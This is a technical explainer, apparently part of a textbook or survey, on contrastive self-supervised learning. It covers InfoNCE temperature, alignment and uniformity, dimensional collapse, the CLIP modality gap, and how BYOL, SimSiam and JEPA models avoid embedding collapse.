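Suppose an input has a cosine of 0.9 with its partner and 0.5 with a single negative. The loss is log(1 + exp(−0.4/τ)), which is 0.018 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.371 at 0.5. Like a large scale factor in face recognition, a low temperature leaves almost no loss for training to reduce once the partner's cosine is clearly higher than the negative's.

With several negatives, the temperature τ also determines how the loss divides its push among them. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) shows that the gradient with respect to a negative's similarity is its softmax probability divided by τ, and that the pull on the partner is as large as all the pushes on the negatives combined. The table shows each negative's share of the push when three negatives have cosines of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.

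| Temperature | Negative at 0.5 | Negative at 0.3 | Negative at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 49.1% | 32.9% | 18.0% |
| 1 | 41.2% | 33.8% | 25.0% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the loss depends only on the closest negative, and only if that negative is closer than the partner. Wang and Liu trained a network on this limiting loss, and it learned nothing useful. As the temperature approaches infinity, the loss pushes every negative away equally, however far away it already is. A network trained on this version did learn, but much less well than with ordinary InfoNCE. The results became competitive when Wang and Liu applied this loss only to the closest negatives, so the benefit of a moderate temperature seems to come from concentrating on those negatives.

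The SimCLR experiments show how much the choice matters. Chen and colleagues measured how often the network picked the right partner and how accurately a linear classifier could then label ImageNet photographs from the network's representations.

| Scores | Temperature | Picked the right partner | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | 0.05 | 90.5% | 59.7% |
| Cosine | 0.1 | 87.8% | 64.4% |
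| Cosine | 0.5 | 68.2% | 60.7% |
| Cosine | 1 | 59.1% | 58.0% |
| Dot product | 10 | 91.7% | 57.2% |
| Dot product | 100 | 92.1% | 57.0% |

The networks that used plain dot products were the best at the training task, picking each input's partner, but the worst at classification. Performance on the training task is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the embeddings, even when they have not collapsed.

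### Alignment and uniformity

In *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, Wang and Isola (2020) describe the two terms of InfoNCE as two properties of the embeddings. Alignment means that positive pairs lie close together. Uniformity means that the embeddings as a whole spread evenly over the unit sphere. With f(x) for the unit-length embedding of x, they measure the properties by

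alignment loss = average over positive pairs of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α

uniformity loss = log of the average over random pairs of exp(−t ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²)

where α and t are positive numbers that the user chooses. With α = 2, the alignment loss is twice the average cosine distance. The uniformity loss is 0 if all embeddings coincide and falls as they spread out.

Averaging the cosines of random pairs would be simpler, but as Wang and Isola point out, every arrangement with a mean of zero minimizes that average, including one with half the embeddings at v and half at −v. The exponential tells such cases apart. These are its values for t = 2 in a space of 128 dimensions:

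| Arrangement | Uniformity loss |
| --- | --- |
| All embeddings equal | 0 |
| Half at v, half at −v | −0.69 |
| Spread evenly over 8 of the dimensions | −3.08 |
| Spread evenly over 64 of the dimensions | −3.88 |
| Spread evenly over all 128 | −3.94 |

Wang and Isola then prove what happens to InfoNCE as the number of negatives M grows:

loss − log M → −(1/τ) × (average cosine of positive pairs) + average over x of log( average over x⁻ of exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ) )

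Here x⁻ is an input drawn at random. Only perfectly aligned encoders minimize the part with positive pairs. If perfectly uniform encoders exist, they minimize the rest. The distance from the limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M, where M is the number of negatives, so quadrupling M halves the upper bound on that distance.

No encoder can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform on a finite dataset. Perfect alignment gives all versions of one photograph the same embedding, so n photographs occupy at most n points, and n points can't cover a sphere evenly. An aligned encoder can at best space the points out. Wang and Isola also prove that the best arrangements of n points approach an even spread as n grows, so with many photographs the result can be close to uniform.

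*The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) argues that at low temperatures, alignment determines which solutions are good, and the repelling (uniformity) term only selects the most spread-out of them. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) proves that if the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution and the batch is unlimited, InfoNCE equals, up to a constant, an alignment loss plus a term that depends only on covariances. InfoNCE is then similar to the penalties that spread embeddings without using negatives.

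If only alignment and uniformity mattered, one could train directly on the sum of their losses. Wang and Isola did this and report results at least as good as InfoNCE's. In *CLEAR* (2026), a model that learns from particle collisions, the embeddings collapsed with the alignment loss alone, and adding the uniformity loss prevented this. Accuracy at identifying particle decays was highest when the two losses had equal weight, but it was still 1.21 to 1.67 percentage points below InfoNCE's. The experiment tried six weightings, so a finer search might narrow the gap.

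### Dimensional collapse

Negatives stop embeddings from all collapsing to one point, but they don't force the embeddings to use every dimension. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs, computed its 128-dimensional embeddings for the validation images, and took the singular values of their covariance matrix. Each singular value gives the variance along one direction. Several were practically zero, so the embeddings lay in a lower-dimensional subspace.

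The uniformity losses above suggest why this can happen under InfoNCE. Losing half of the 128 dimensions raises the uniformity loss only from −3.94 to −3.88, because random directions are nearly perpendicular in 64 dimensions too. Even a weak force towards fewer dimensions could outweigh such a small penalty. Jing and colleagues identify two such forces, using linear networks that they can analyse exactly.

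#### Augmentation that varies more than the data

Consider a network with a single weight matrix W, whose training inputs come in pairs that differ by random noise, the augmentation. With infinitely small steps, W changes at the rate

dW/dt = W(Σ₀ − Σ₁)

where Σ₀ records how much different inputs differ in each direction and Σ₁ how much two versions of the same input differ. Both are weighted by softmax probabilities. If the versions differ more than the inputs do along some direction, Σ₀ − Σ₁ has a negative eigenvalue. Treating Σ₀ − Σ₁ as fixed, Jing and colleagues show that the weights for that direction shrink exponentially. With an eigenvalue of −0.5, less than 1% of them is left after 10 units of time.

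This kind of collapse is partly intended. A designer who distorts colours strongly is training the network to ignore colour, which it does by dropping the colour directions. This becomes a problem if a later task, such as telling flowers apart, depends on colour.

#### The low-rank bias of deeper networks

Dimensions can also go unused when the augmentation is mild, provided that the network has more than one layer. Jing and colleagues study a network that multiplies its input by W₁ and then by W₂. They prove that, under certain conditions, the two matrices line up during training, so that each direction passes through one scaling factor in W₁ and one in W₂. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the factors for a direction, then

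dσ₁/dt = σ₁σ₂² × c and dσ₂/dt = σ₂σ₁² × c

where c measures how much the data favour that direction. A factor's growth rate depends on the other factor, so directions that start weak grow slowly.

Suppose c is 1 for two directions, one starting with both factors at 0.5 and the other with both at 0.1. After 1.9 units of time, the larger factors have reached 2.24 and the smaller ones 0.102, so the ratio between the two directions' total scaling has grown from 25 to about 480. In a one-layer network, both directions would have grown by the same factor of 6.7.

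The weak directions keep growing here, so they don't strictly collapse, but they stay smaller than the strong ones. Once the network can distinguish pairs using the strong directions, the softmax probabilities of the negatives fall and the gradient fades before the weak directions catch up. In a simulation with 16 dimensions, the smallest few singular values stayed far below the rest.

### The projection head

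SimCLR applies its loss to the output of a small extra network, called a projection head, that maps the encoder's 2,048 numbers to 128. After training, the user discards the head and keeps the encoder.

Jing and colleagues got an ImageNet accuracy of 66.5% with a two-layer nonlinear projection head, 61.1% with a linear head and 51.5% with none. The encoder's output showed dimensional collapse only when there was no head. The head confines the collapse to its own 128-number output, which isn't used after training.

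Chen and colleagues found direct evidence that the head discards information. They trained small networks to recognize how an image had been altered, using either the encoder's output or the head's.

| Task | Guessing | From the encoder's output | From the head's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |

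The theory of Jing and colleagues predicts that a linear head only needs to scale coordinates, since adjacent layers line up anyway, and that it can drop most coordinates from the start. They therefore replaced the head with a fixed rule that passes only the first part of the encoder's output to the loss. This reached 62.7%, slightly better than the trained linear head. It works because the encoder's last block adds its output to a copy of its input, and the copy carries useful information into the coordinates left out of the loss, so the block in effect acts as a nonlinear head. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain why nonlinear heads prevent the collapse.

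### The need for many negatives

Contrastive training can take a lot of computation because each input needs many negatives to compare with. SimCLR gets them from the batch, which contains two altered copies of each photograph. Its largest batch, made from 8,192 photographs, provides 16,382 negatives for each input. Training with a batch of 4,096 photographs took 128 of Google's specialized processor cores about an hour and a half for 100 epochs. MoCo avoids large batches by storing up to 65,536 embeddings from earlier batches and using them as negatives.

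Van den Oord and colleagues give one theoretical argument for using many negatives. They prove that the mutual information between an input and its partner, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, is at least log N minus the loss, where N counts the partner and the negatives together. The loss can't go below zero, so with 256 candidates this lower bound can't exceed 5.55 nats (8 bits), however good the encoder is. However, Wang and Isola cite evidence that tightening the bound often makes embeddings worse, which weakens the argument.

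The practical benefit of very large batches is also limited. In the SimCLR experiments, large batches performed clearly better after 100 epochs, but the gap shrank or disappeared with longer training, as long as the batches were reshuffled. Longer training also provides more negatives in total. Wang and Liu's version that used only the closest negatives worked well too, which suggests that many of the others contribute little.

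A large supply of negatives still helps in finding close ones, and it makes training more like the search tasks people use the embeddings for. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) relates the loss with many negatives to similarity search on data that the encoder has never seen.

### Negatives that are really similar

InfoNCE treats every other image in the batch as unrelated. If two photographs both show golden retrievers, the loss pushes their representations apart. Such pairs are called false negatives, and they do the most harm at low temperatures, where the closest negatives receive nearly all of the push.

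Wang and Liu call the resulting trade-off the uniformity-tolerance dilemma. They measure tolerance as the average cosine between images of the same class. Lowering the temperature made the embeddings more uniform and less tolerant. On CIFAR-10, a temperature of 0.07 spread the images out almost evenly, while 0.2 produced visibly separate clusters. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) proposed adapting the temperature during training.

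A more recent reply is that false negatives hardly matter if there are many classes. In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025) compare a variant of InfoNCE, which leaves the partner out of the repelling term, with a loss that uses labels to leave out all images of the same class as well. For C classes of equal size, they prove that the two losses differ by at most

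log(1 + e²/(C − 1))

This is 0.60 for 10 classes, 0.07 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000. They also report that the measured difference shrinks as the number of classes grows, and that training on the label-free loss brings the other loss close to its minimum.

The theorem guarantees less at the temperatures people use. Luthra and colleagues write the loss without a temperature, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. The factor e² in their bound is the largest possible ratio between the exponentials of two cosines, e¹ and e⁻¹. With a temperature of τ, it becomes e^(2/τ). For 1,000 classes, the bound is only 0.05 at τ = 0.5, but at τ = 0.1 it is 13, which is too large to guarantee anything. The bound is therefore weakest at low temperatures, where false negatives are most harmful, so only experiments can justify ignoring them there.

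The bound also holds for any way of dividing the images into classes of that size, even a random one, so it can't by itself explain why the clusters match real categories. Wang and Liu point out that the loss doesn't change if two photographs, along with all their altered versions, swap embeddings. They attribute the sensible clusters to heavy augmentation and the network's tendency to give similar images similar embeddings.

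### The gap between images and text

CLIP applies InfoNCE in both directions between images and captions, with a separate encoder for each. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that images and captions occupy separate regions of the sphere, so a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" do not end up at almost the same point. In CLIP, the centres of the two regions are 0.82 apart.

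A simple model shows how this can coexist with good results. Suppose every embedding consists of a content part of length 0.8 and one extra coordinate, which is 0.6 for images and −0.6 for captions. If c is the cosine between two content parts, then

image and caption: cosine = 0.64c − 0.36

image and image: cosine = 0.64c + 0.36

The −0.36 is the same for every caption, so it cancels in the softmax and doesn't change the ranking of captions. The factor 0.64 has the same effect as a higher temperature. But scores for different kinds of pairs are no longer comparable. An image and its perfect caption have a cosine of 0.28, while two images with nothing in common have a cosine of 0.36. A search that mixes images and captions in one list could rank an irrelevant image above the right caption.

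#### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap exists before training. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between the embeddings from an image network with random weights, so the embeddings lay in a narrow cone. Two encoders with different random weights produce embeddings in two different cones.

Training then preserves the gap or creates it. Liang and colleagues trained two CLIP models. One started from the ordinary initialization, with a gap of 1.19. For the other, they first rotated the caption embeddings onto the image embeddings, which cut the gap to 0.04. After training at a temperature of 0.01, the gaps were 1.30 and 0.75, respectively. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also found a gap after removing the causes that earlier work had suspected, and proposed the name "contrastive gap".

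A gap can form between two encoders' embeddings even without the differences between images and language. In the clearest test, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on pairs of altered images of the same handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the centres of their embeddings moved 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier could tell with 100% accuracy which encoder an embedding came from. At temperatures of about 0.09 and above, the distance was around 0.07 and the classifier did no better than chance.

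Mager and colleagues trace the effect to pairs that the encoders can't match correctly. If a wrong caption scores 0.05 higher than the right one, the loss at a temperature of 0.01 is about 5. Multiplying all differences by 0.64, as the gap does in the model above, reduces that loss to about 3.2. The loss on correctly matched pairs barely rises, because it is already close to zero. This explanation agrees with a small simulation by Liang and colleagues, in which closing the gap raised the loss only if some pairs were mismatched.

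Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* The loss is lowest when there is no gap, but many arrangements with a gap have almost the same loss. They prove that if the two sets of embeddings start as tight, distant clusters, training first flattens each cluster along the line between them. Once all images share one coordinate along that line and all captions share another, the gradient along it vanishes under conditions that hold approximately late in training, so the gap stays. This explains why an existing gap survives, but not why one opened between the encoders that Mager and colleagues started at the same point.

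#### Whether to close it

Mager and colleagues propose a loss that changes the negatives by swapping the image and caption embeddings in some of the pairs, so that a few comparisons are between two images or two captions. A constant offset no longer cancels in those comparisons. They fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs and tested how often the right caption ranked first for an image. They also tested zero-shot classification, in which CLIP labels an image by choosing the closest caption from a set, such as "A photo of a dog".

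| Loss | Temperature | Gap | Right caption first | ImageNet, zero-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InfoNCE | 0.01 | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| InfoNCE | 0.7 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| InfoNCE with added alignment and uniformity terms | 0.01 | 0.12 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| 1% of pairs swapped | 0.02 | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| 50% of pairs swapped | 0.02 | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

Swapping a few pairs gave the best zero-shot accuracy, but the size of the gap can't be the reason, because two of the methods ended with the same gap of 0.12 and differed by more than 10 points in accuracy. The versions with swapped pairs used a slightly higher temperature than the baseline, which may account for some of the gain.

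Other studies also show that a smaller gap doesn't guarantee better results. Liang and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 90.8% by widening the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) and *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) both cite cases in which narrowing the gap didn't help or made performance worse.

A more reliable benefit of closing the gap after training is resistance to noise. Chowers and colleagues shift all caption embeddings towards the images by the same vector, after removing any component along which the captions differ. The shift changes an image's squared distance to every caption by the same amount, so each image keeps its nearest caption and accuracy stays the same. But small errors in the caption embeddings are less likely to change which caption is nearest. In their tests on several CLIP-style models,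 the shift made results more stable when they added random noise or stored the embeddings at lower precision. It also improved accuracy on questions about images when they reworded the candidate answers, although their theory doesn't cover that case.

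## Avoiding collapse without negative pairs

BYOL and SimSiam learn useful image embeddings from positive pairs alone, although an encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have the lowest possible loss. Both methods pass one embedding of each pair through a small extra network, the predictor, and treat the other embedding as a constant when they compute the gradient. The collapsed solution still exists, but training usually doesn't reach it. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but none is complete.

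### BYOL

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, started from an experiment with a network whose weights were random and never changed. A linear classifier trained on this network's representations reached only 1.4% on ImageNet. But when they trained a second network to predict the first one's outputs, the second network's representations reached 18.8%. A network can thus learn something better than its target, and BYOL exploits this continuously by letting the target slowly follow the network being trained. Each training step works as follows:

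1. Make two altered views of a photograph, much as SimCLR does.
2. Pass the first view through the online network, which consists of an encoder, a projection head and a predictor. Call the result p.
3. Pass the second view through the target network, which has an encoder and a projection head of the same design but with its own weights, and no predictor. Call the result z′.
4. Compute the loss 2 − 2 cos(p, z′), which is twice the cosine distance. Swap the two views, compute it again, and add the two values.
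5. Take a gradient step on the online network's weights θ only.
6. Move the target's weights ξ slightly towards the online weights: ξ ← mξ + (1 − m)θ.

The number m starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 during training. At 0.996, the target closes 0.4% of the gap at each step, so closing half the gap takes about 173 steps. After training, the user keeps only the online encoder. With the standard ResNet-50 network, BYOL reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR.

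Grill and colleagues then changed one part at a time and trained each version for 300 epochs.

| Version | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Moving-average target, m = 0.99 | 72.5% |
| Slower target, m = 0.999 | 69.8% |
| Faster target, m = 0.9 | 68.4% |
| Target never changes, m = 1 | 18.8% |
| Target copies the online network at every step, m = 0 | 0.3% |
| Moving-average target but no predictor | 0.2% |

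Because BYOL needs no negatives, its accuracy was stable for batches of 256 to 4,096 images, while SimCLR's fell quickly as the batch shrank. BYOL also depends less on colour distortion. When random cropping was the only alteration, its accuracy was 59.4%, compared with 40.3% for SimCLR. Grill and colleagues suggest that BYOL's objective, unlike SimCLR's, encourages the network to keep any information that the target's embedding contains, even when colour alone would be enough to match the views.

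### SimSiam

SimSiam is simpler because both views go through the same encoder. In the pseudocode below, f is the encoder with its projection head, h is the predictor, and stop(z) has the same value as z but lets no gradient through.

```
for each batch x:
    x1, x2 = alter(x), alter(x)
    z1, z2 = f(x1), f(x2)
    p1, p2 = h(z1), h(z2)
    loss = -cos(p1, stop(z2))/2 - cos(p2, stop(z1))/2
    take a gradient step on f and h
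```

The encoder gets no gradient through z2 in the first half of the loss, but it gets one through p2 in the second half.

SimSiam is nearly the same as the version of BYOL that scored 0.3%, in which the target copies the online network at every step. The predictor's learning rate seems to explain much of the difference in accuracy. When Grill and colleagues removed the target network but gave the predictor a higher learning rate than the rest of the network, accuracy was 66.5%. The moving average is therefore not essential for avoiding collapse, though it seems to help in long runs. In a comparison by Chen and He, SimSiam scored 68.1% to BYOL's 66.5% after 100 epochs, but 71.3% to BYOL's 74.3% after 800.

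SimSiam collapses when stop-gradient is removed, so its other parts can't prevent collapse by themselves. Chen and He also varied those parts, training each version for 100 epochs.

| Version | ImageNet accuracy | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original settings | 67.7% | Learned |
| No predictor | 0.1% | Collapsed |
| Predictor fixed at random weights | 1.5% | Loss stayed high, training did not converge |
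| Predictor's learning rate held constant | 68.1% | Learned |
| Same, without batch normalization in the head and predictor | 34.6% | Learned poorly, no collapse |
| Same, with batch normalization in their hidden layers only | 67.4% | Learned |
| Same, with batch normalization on the predictor's output too | Unstable | Loss oscillated, no collapse |

A fixed predictor fails because it can't adapt to the changing embeddings. Batch normalization mainly makes training easier.

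Chen and He also replaced cosine similarity with cross-entropy. They used a softmax to turn the coordinates of each output into probabilities, and the loss compared the two sets of probabilities. The network still learned without collapsing, so avoiding collapse does not depend on cosine similarity.

### Why stop-gradient needs a predictor

Without a predictor, the two halves of SimSiam's loss together undo the effect of stop-gradient. The full gradient of −cos(z1, z2) has two parts, one that passes through z1 and one that passes through z2. Removing the predictor leaves the loss

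−½ cos(z1, stop(z2)) − ½ cos(z2, stop(z1))

The first term contributes half of the gradient through z1, and the second contributes half of the gradient through z2. Their sum is half of the full gradient, so the network trains as it would without stop-gradient at half the learning rate, and it collapses.

With a predictor, the gradients of the two loss terms no longer add up to the gradient of the loss without stop-gradient. The first term blocks the gradient that would reach z2 as a target. The second term's gradient reaches z2 through the predictor, so it differs from the blocked one.

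Chen and He note that this derivation covers only the symmetrized loss, but SimSiam also failed without a predictor when they used just one of the two terms. The derivation can be extended to explain that result, because both views come from the same random process and the choice of which to call x1 is arbitrary. Averaged over many draws, the part of the gradient through z1 therefore equals the part through z2, so one term alone again gives half of the full gradient.

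### The dynamics of a linear predictor

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, analyse linear networks trained on squared Euclidean distance. Their equations are easiest to follow when every input is a single number x with mean 0 and variance 1. A view is x plus random noise, also of variance 1. The encoder multiplies a view by w, the predictor multiplies the result by p, and training minimizes the average of

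½(p w x₁ − w x₂)²

The best value of p is 0.5, because half the variance of a view is noise that the other view doesn't share. The table shows how fast gradient descent with very small steps changes w, relative to w's current size. Negative rates mean the encoder collapses by shrinking towards zero.

| Predictor p | With stop-gradient: p(1 − 2p) | Without: −(2p² − 2p + 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | +0.125 | −1.625 |
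| 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 1 (same as no predictor) | −1 | −2 |

When p is below 0.5, the predictions are too small, and increasing w enlarges them. It also enlarges the target, but stop-gradient leaves this effect out of the gradient, so w grows. Without stop-gradient, w always shrinks. With no predictor, w shrinks with or without stop-gradient, but exactly half as fast with it.

The predictor p also learns, moving towards 0.5 at a speed proportional to w². If p starts high and w starts small, the encoder can shrink to zero before the predictor adapts. If α is the predictor's learning rate divided by the encoder's, then without weight decay w² − p²/α stays constant, and the encoder won't collapse if this quantity starts positive. A faster predictor makes that condition easier to meet, which fits the experiments by Grill and colleagues. But a very fast predictor leaves the encoder little time to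 grow. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, w² gains 0.24 when α is 1 and only 0.024 when α is 10.

Grill and colleagues propose that BYOL avoids collapse because its predictor stays close to the best possible one. The loss is then the part of the target that can't be predicted from the online embedding, and discarding information from the embedding can't reduce it. They found some support for this in an experiment without a target network, where a linear predictor recomputed as the best fit to each batch reached 52.5% accuracy on ImageNet instead of collapsing. But when Tian and colleagues inserted a best-fit predictor at every step on STL-10, another image dataset, accuracy was about 40%, compared with 74.5% for a linear predictor trained by gradient descent. In the one-number model, the encoder has stopped growing when the predictor is at its best value of 0.5, which may explain the lower accuracy.

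Weight decay adds a threshold below which the predictor collapses. It gradually erases the effect of the starting values until w² = p²/α, after which p changes at the rate p²(1 − 2p) − ηp, where η is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.08, this rate is zero at p = 0, 0.1 and 0.4. A predictor that starts below 0.1 falls to 0, and one that starts above it settles at 0.4. If η exceeds 0.125, only the collapsed state, p = 0, remains. SimSiam's cosine loss ignores the overall scale of the embeddings, so this limit on η does not apply directly to it.

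In a network with many dimensions, each direction of the embeddings behaves like a separate one-dimensional model only when the noise is equally strong in every direction, the predictor's matrix is symmetric, and the target is always a scaled copy of the online encoder. Under these assumptions and some further conditions, Tian and colleagues prove that the predictor's main directions line up with those of the embeddings.

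DirectPred tests this theory by calculating the predictor instead of training it. It measures how strongly the embeddings vary along each direction and sets the predictor's strength there to roughly the square root of that variance. After 300 epochs on ImageNet, DirectPred reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor. It is impressive that a formula from such a simple model can replace a trained component. However, the theory assumes that the predictor is symmetric, and this can matter a great deal. SimSiam scored 0.1% on ImageNet with a symmetric linear predictor and 68.1% with an unrestricted one. The theory does predict that a symmetric predictor can work without a moving average if it learns faster, and experiments on STL-10 and CIFAR-10 confirmed this.

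### What the moving average contributes

*Drive vs. Decay* drops the assumption that the target is a scaled copy of the encoder. It studies joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that see part of an input and predict the embedding of the rest or the whole. For each direction, it compares a drive that makes the embeddings grow with a decay that shrinks them. Embeddings can grow from the collapsed state only if the ratio of drive to decay exceeds 1. In the one-number model this ratio is 1/(2p), so it is 2 at p = 0.25 and 1 at p = 0.5.

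The moving average changes how fast w grows but not whether it grows. At p = 0.25, w grows at a rate of 0.125 if the target follows instantly, 0.046 if the target closes the gap at a rate of 0.1, and 0.009 if it closes the gap at a rate of 0.01. By the same logic, a slow target slows a collapse without stopping it. The theory only covers behaviour near the collapsed state, so it can't explain why BYOL's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 0.3% when the target followed instantly and the other settings were unchanged.

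The ratio also implies that starting the predictor with large weights is risky. Across more than 800 small networks trained on tables of data, larger starting weights were associated with lower accuracy. Among networks that saw most of each input, average accuracy, normalized within each dataset, fell from 0.87 to 0.59. Starting the predictor close to the identity, so that it roughly copies its input, raised the ImageNet-100 accuracy of I-JEPA, an image model, from 37.1% to 42.7%. Freezing that predictor at its starting weights made the embeddings collapse and eliminated the gain, so the predictor still had to learn.

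### Alternating optimization

Chen and He suggest that SimSiam in effect solves a problem with two sets of unknowns, the encoder's weights and a stored target for each image. One can solve it by alternating between two steps, much as k-means clustering alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centres. The first step trains the encoder to match the stored targets. The second replaces each target with the image's average embedding over all its views. Stop-gradient follows because the targets are constants during the first step.

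On this account, SimSiam approximates this scheme by taking one gradient step instead of training fully and using one random view instead of the average over views. The predictor would then make up for the missing average by learning to predict it.

Two experiments support the idea. In the first, Chen and He computed SimSiam's targets in advance and held them fixed for many steps. SimSiam still worked, and updating the targets every 10 or 100 steps gave slightly better results than updating them at every step. In the second, they removed the predictor and used a running average of each image's embeddings as its target. This version reached 55.0% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for SimSiam with neither a predictor nor a running average.

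The alternating optimization account describes what SimSiam may be solving, but Chen and He say it doesn't explain why SimSiam avoids collapse. A constant encoder with constant targets solves the alternating problem perfectly. They suggest that training is unlikely to reach this solution because a randomly initialized network produces varied outputs and no step adjusts all the targets jointly.

The alternation can't be the whole explanation, because in a linear network it gradually discards dimensions. Suppose the inputs vary equally in two directions, with variance 1, and the views add noise of variance 0.25 in the first and 1 in the second. Each full round multiplies the encoder's weights by 0.8 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. After ten rounds, the ratio of the first to the second has grown about 110-fold, and cosine similarity depends almost entirely on the first direction.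 Real networks may behave better, but something beyond the alternation has to preserve the weaker directions.

### The mutual-information account

Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, start from a lower bound on the mutual information between the embeddings of two views. With cosine similarity as the score, the bound is

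average cosine of positive pairs − log( average of exp(cosine) over random pairs )

The first term is the negative of SimSiam's loss, apart from the predictor. The second is close to the repelling term of InfoNCE at a temperature of 1. A constant encoder gets the maximum of 1 on the first term, but the second term cancels it, so the bound is 0. BYOL and SimSiam leave out the second term, and Sabby and colleagues argue that the predictor stands in for it. They also derive stop-gradient from improving the bound for one encoder at a time while holding the other fixed.

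In a test on CIFAR-10, two encoders that took turns learned with both terms but collapsed without the second. Adding predictors prevented the collapse even without the second term. SimSiam also collapsed without its predictor, but with the second term in place of the predictor it reached 88.4%, close to the original's 89.7%.

These experiments show that either a predictor or the second term is enough to prevent collapse in this setting. They don't show that the predictor approximates the second term, since two different methods can prevent the same failure. When SimSiam's loss compares unrelated images, SimSiam becomes a contrastive method, so it is unsurprising that it can then do without a predictor.

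The theory guarantees that taking turns improves the bound only under conditions that Sabby and colleagues call idealized, including that the second term hardly changes as the weights change. That condition fails during a collapse, which is the case the theory needs to rule out, because the second term rises from about 0 to 1. A higher bound also doesn't guarantee better embeddings. Among the methods that use stop-gradient, the two-encoder prototype had the highest estimates of mutual information on CIFAR-10, but BYOL classified images better on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100.

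### Is there a loss that training minimizes?

Grill and colleagues conjectured that BYOL isn't gradient descent on any loss. Ponce and colleagues prove this for squared distance, both with a moving-average target and with stop-gradient alone. They also prove that for typical data, meaning any data that don't satisfy certain special equations, neither procedure minimizes the loss it is based on, and if either converges, it doesn't converge to a collapsed solution.

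In the one-number model, the stop-gradient updates cannot come from a loss unless w is zero. If they did, the loss's mixed second derivatives would be the same in either order. The updates use w(2p² − p) as the derivative with respect to w and w²(2p − 1) as the derivative with respect to p. Differentiating the first with respect to p gives w(4p − 1), and differentiating the second with respect to w gives w(4p − 2). These differ by w, so they are equal only when w is zero.

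Ponce and colleagues conclude that the procedures don't optimize any well-defined function, but they prove only that the procedures aren't gradient descent on a fixed function. Some quantity could still fall steadily during training. In the one-number model without weight decay, for example, the squared gap between p and its best value of 0.5 never rises.

For linear networks, Ponce and colleagues also prove that the states where training can come to rest are, in general, stable, so a network that starts close enough to one converges to it. Longer training therefore shouldn't turn a useful solution into a collapsed one, though the result doesn't guarantee that a useful solution exists or that training finds it. By contrast, training through both branches always ends in collapse in this setting.

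They ran 10,000 simulated trials with one-dimensional inputs, two-dimensional embeddings and random settings. A moving-average target led to a useful solution in 92.8% of trials, and stop-gradient alone did in 82.0%. All the other runs ended with every weight at zero. About half of the settings in the ranges they give have no useful solution, so these percentages presumably exclude them.

A more realistic test used the code of V-JEPA, a model that predicts the embeddings of hidden parts of a video, to train a video network for 300,000 steps with stop-gradient alone and with a moving-average target. Neither procedure minimized the original loss, and the weights were still changing when training ended. This is weak evidence that the procedures don't converge, because with a constant learning rate, random batches would have kept the weights changing under an ordinary loss too. Accuracy at recognizing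 actions first rose with both procedures, then fell with stop-gradient alone but levelled off with the moving-average target. The late fall matters more in practice, since the linear theory doesn't predict it.

### Image and video encoders since 2025

Many recent encoders still use these devices, but often without cosine distance. *Human-JEPA* (2026) traces the video line from V-JEPA to V-JEPA 2 in 2025 and V-JEPA 2.1 in 2026. According to *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026), most models in this family compare embeddings by absolute or squared differences and avoid collapse with a predictor and a moving-average target. *MJEPA* (2026) extends the same method to video with sound. The system in *Predicting Sight and Sound* also adds two terms to the loss so that it doesn't rely on the moving average alone.

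DINOv3, an image encoder with 6.7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2025, is trained using a student network that learns to match a teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025). To prevent collapse, the training also balances how the images in a batch are distributed over a set of learned categories and adds a penalty that spreads the embeddings of different images apart.

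Even with these safeguards, part of DINOv3's representation deteriorated. DINOv3 produces one embedding for the whole image and one for each small patch, and tasks such as outlining objects depend on the patch embeddings. Accuracy at classifying whole images kept rising throughout training, but accuracy at outlining objects fell after about 200,000 steps, and in the largest model it ended below its early level. The cosine similarity between the patch embeddings and the whole-image embedding rose, and patches became similar to unrelated patches in the same image, which checking only whole-image embeddings would not have revealed.

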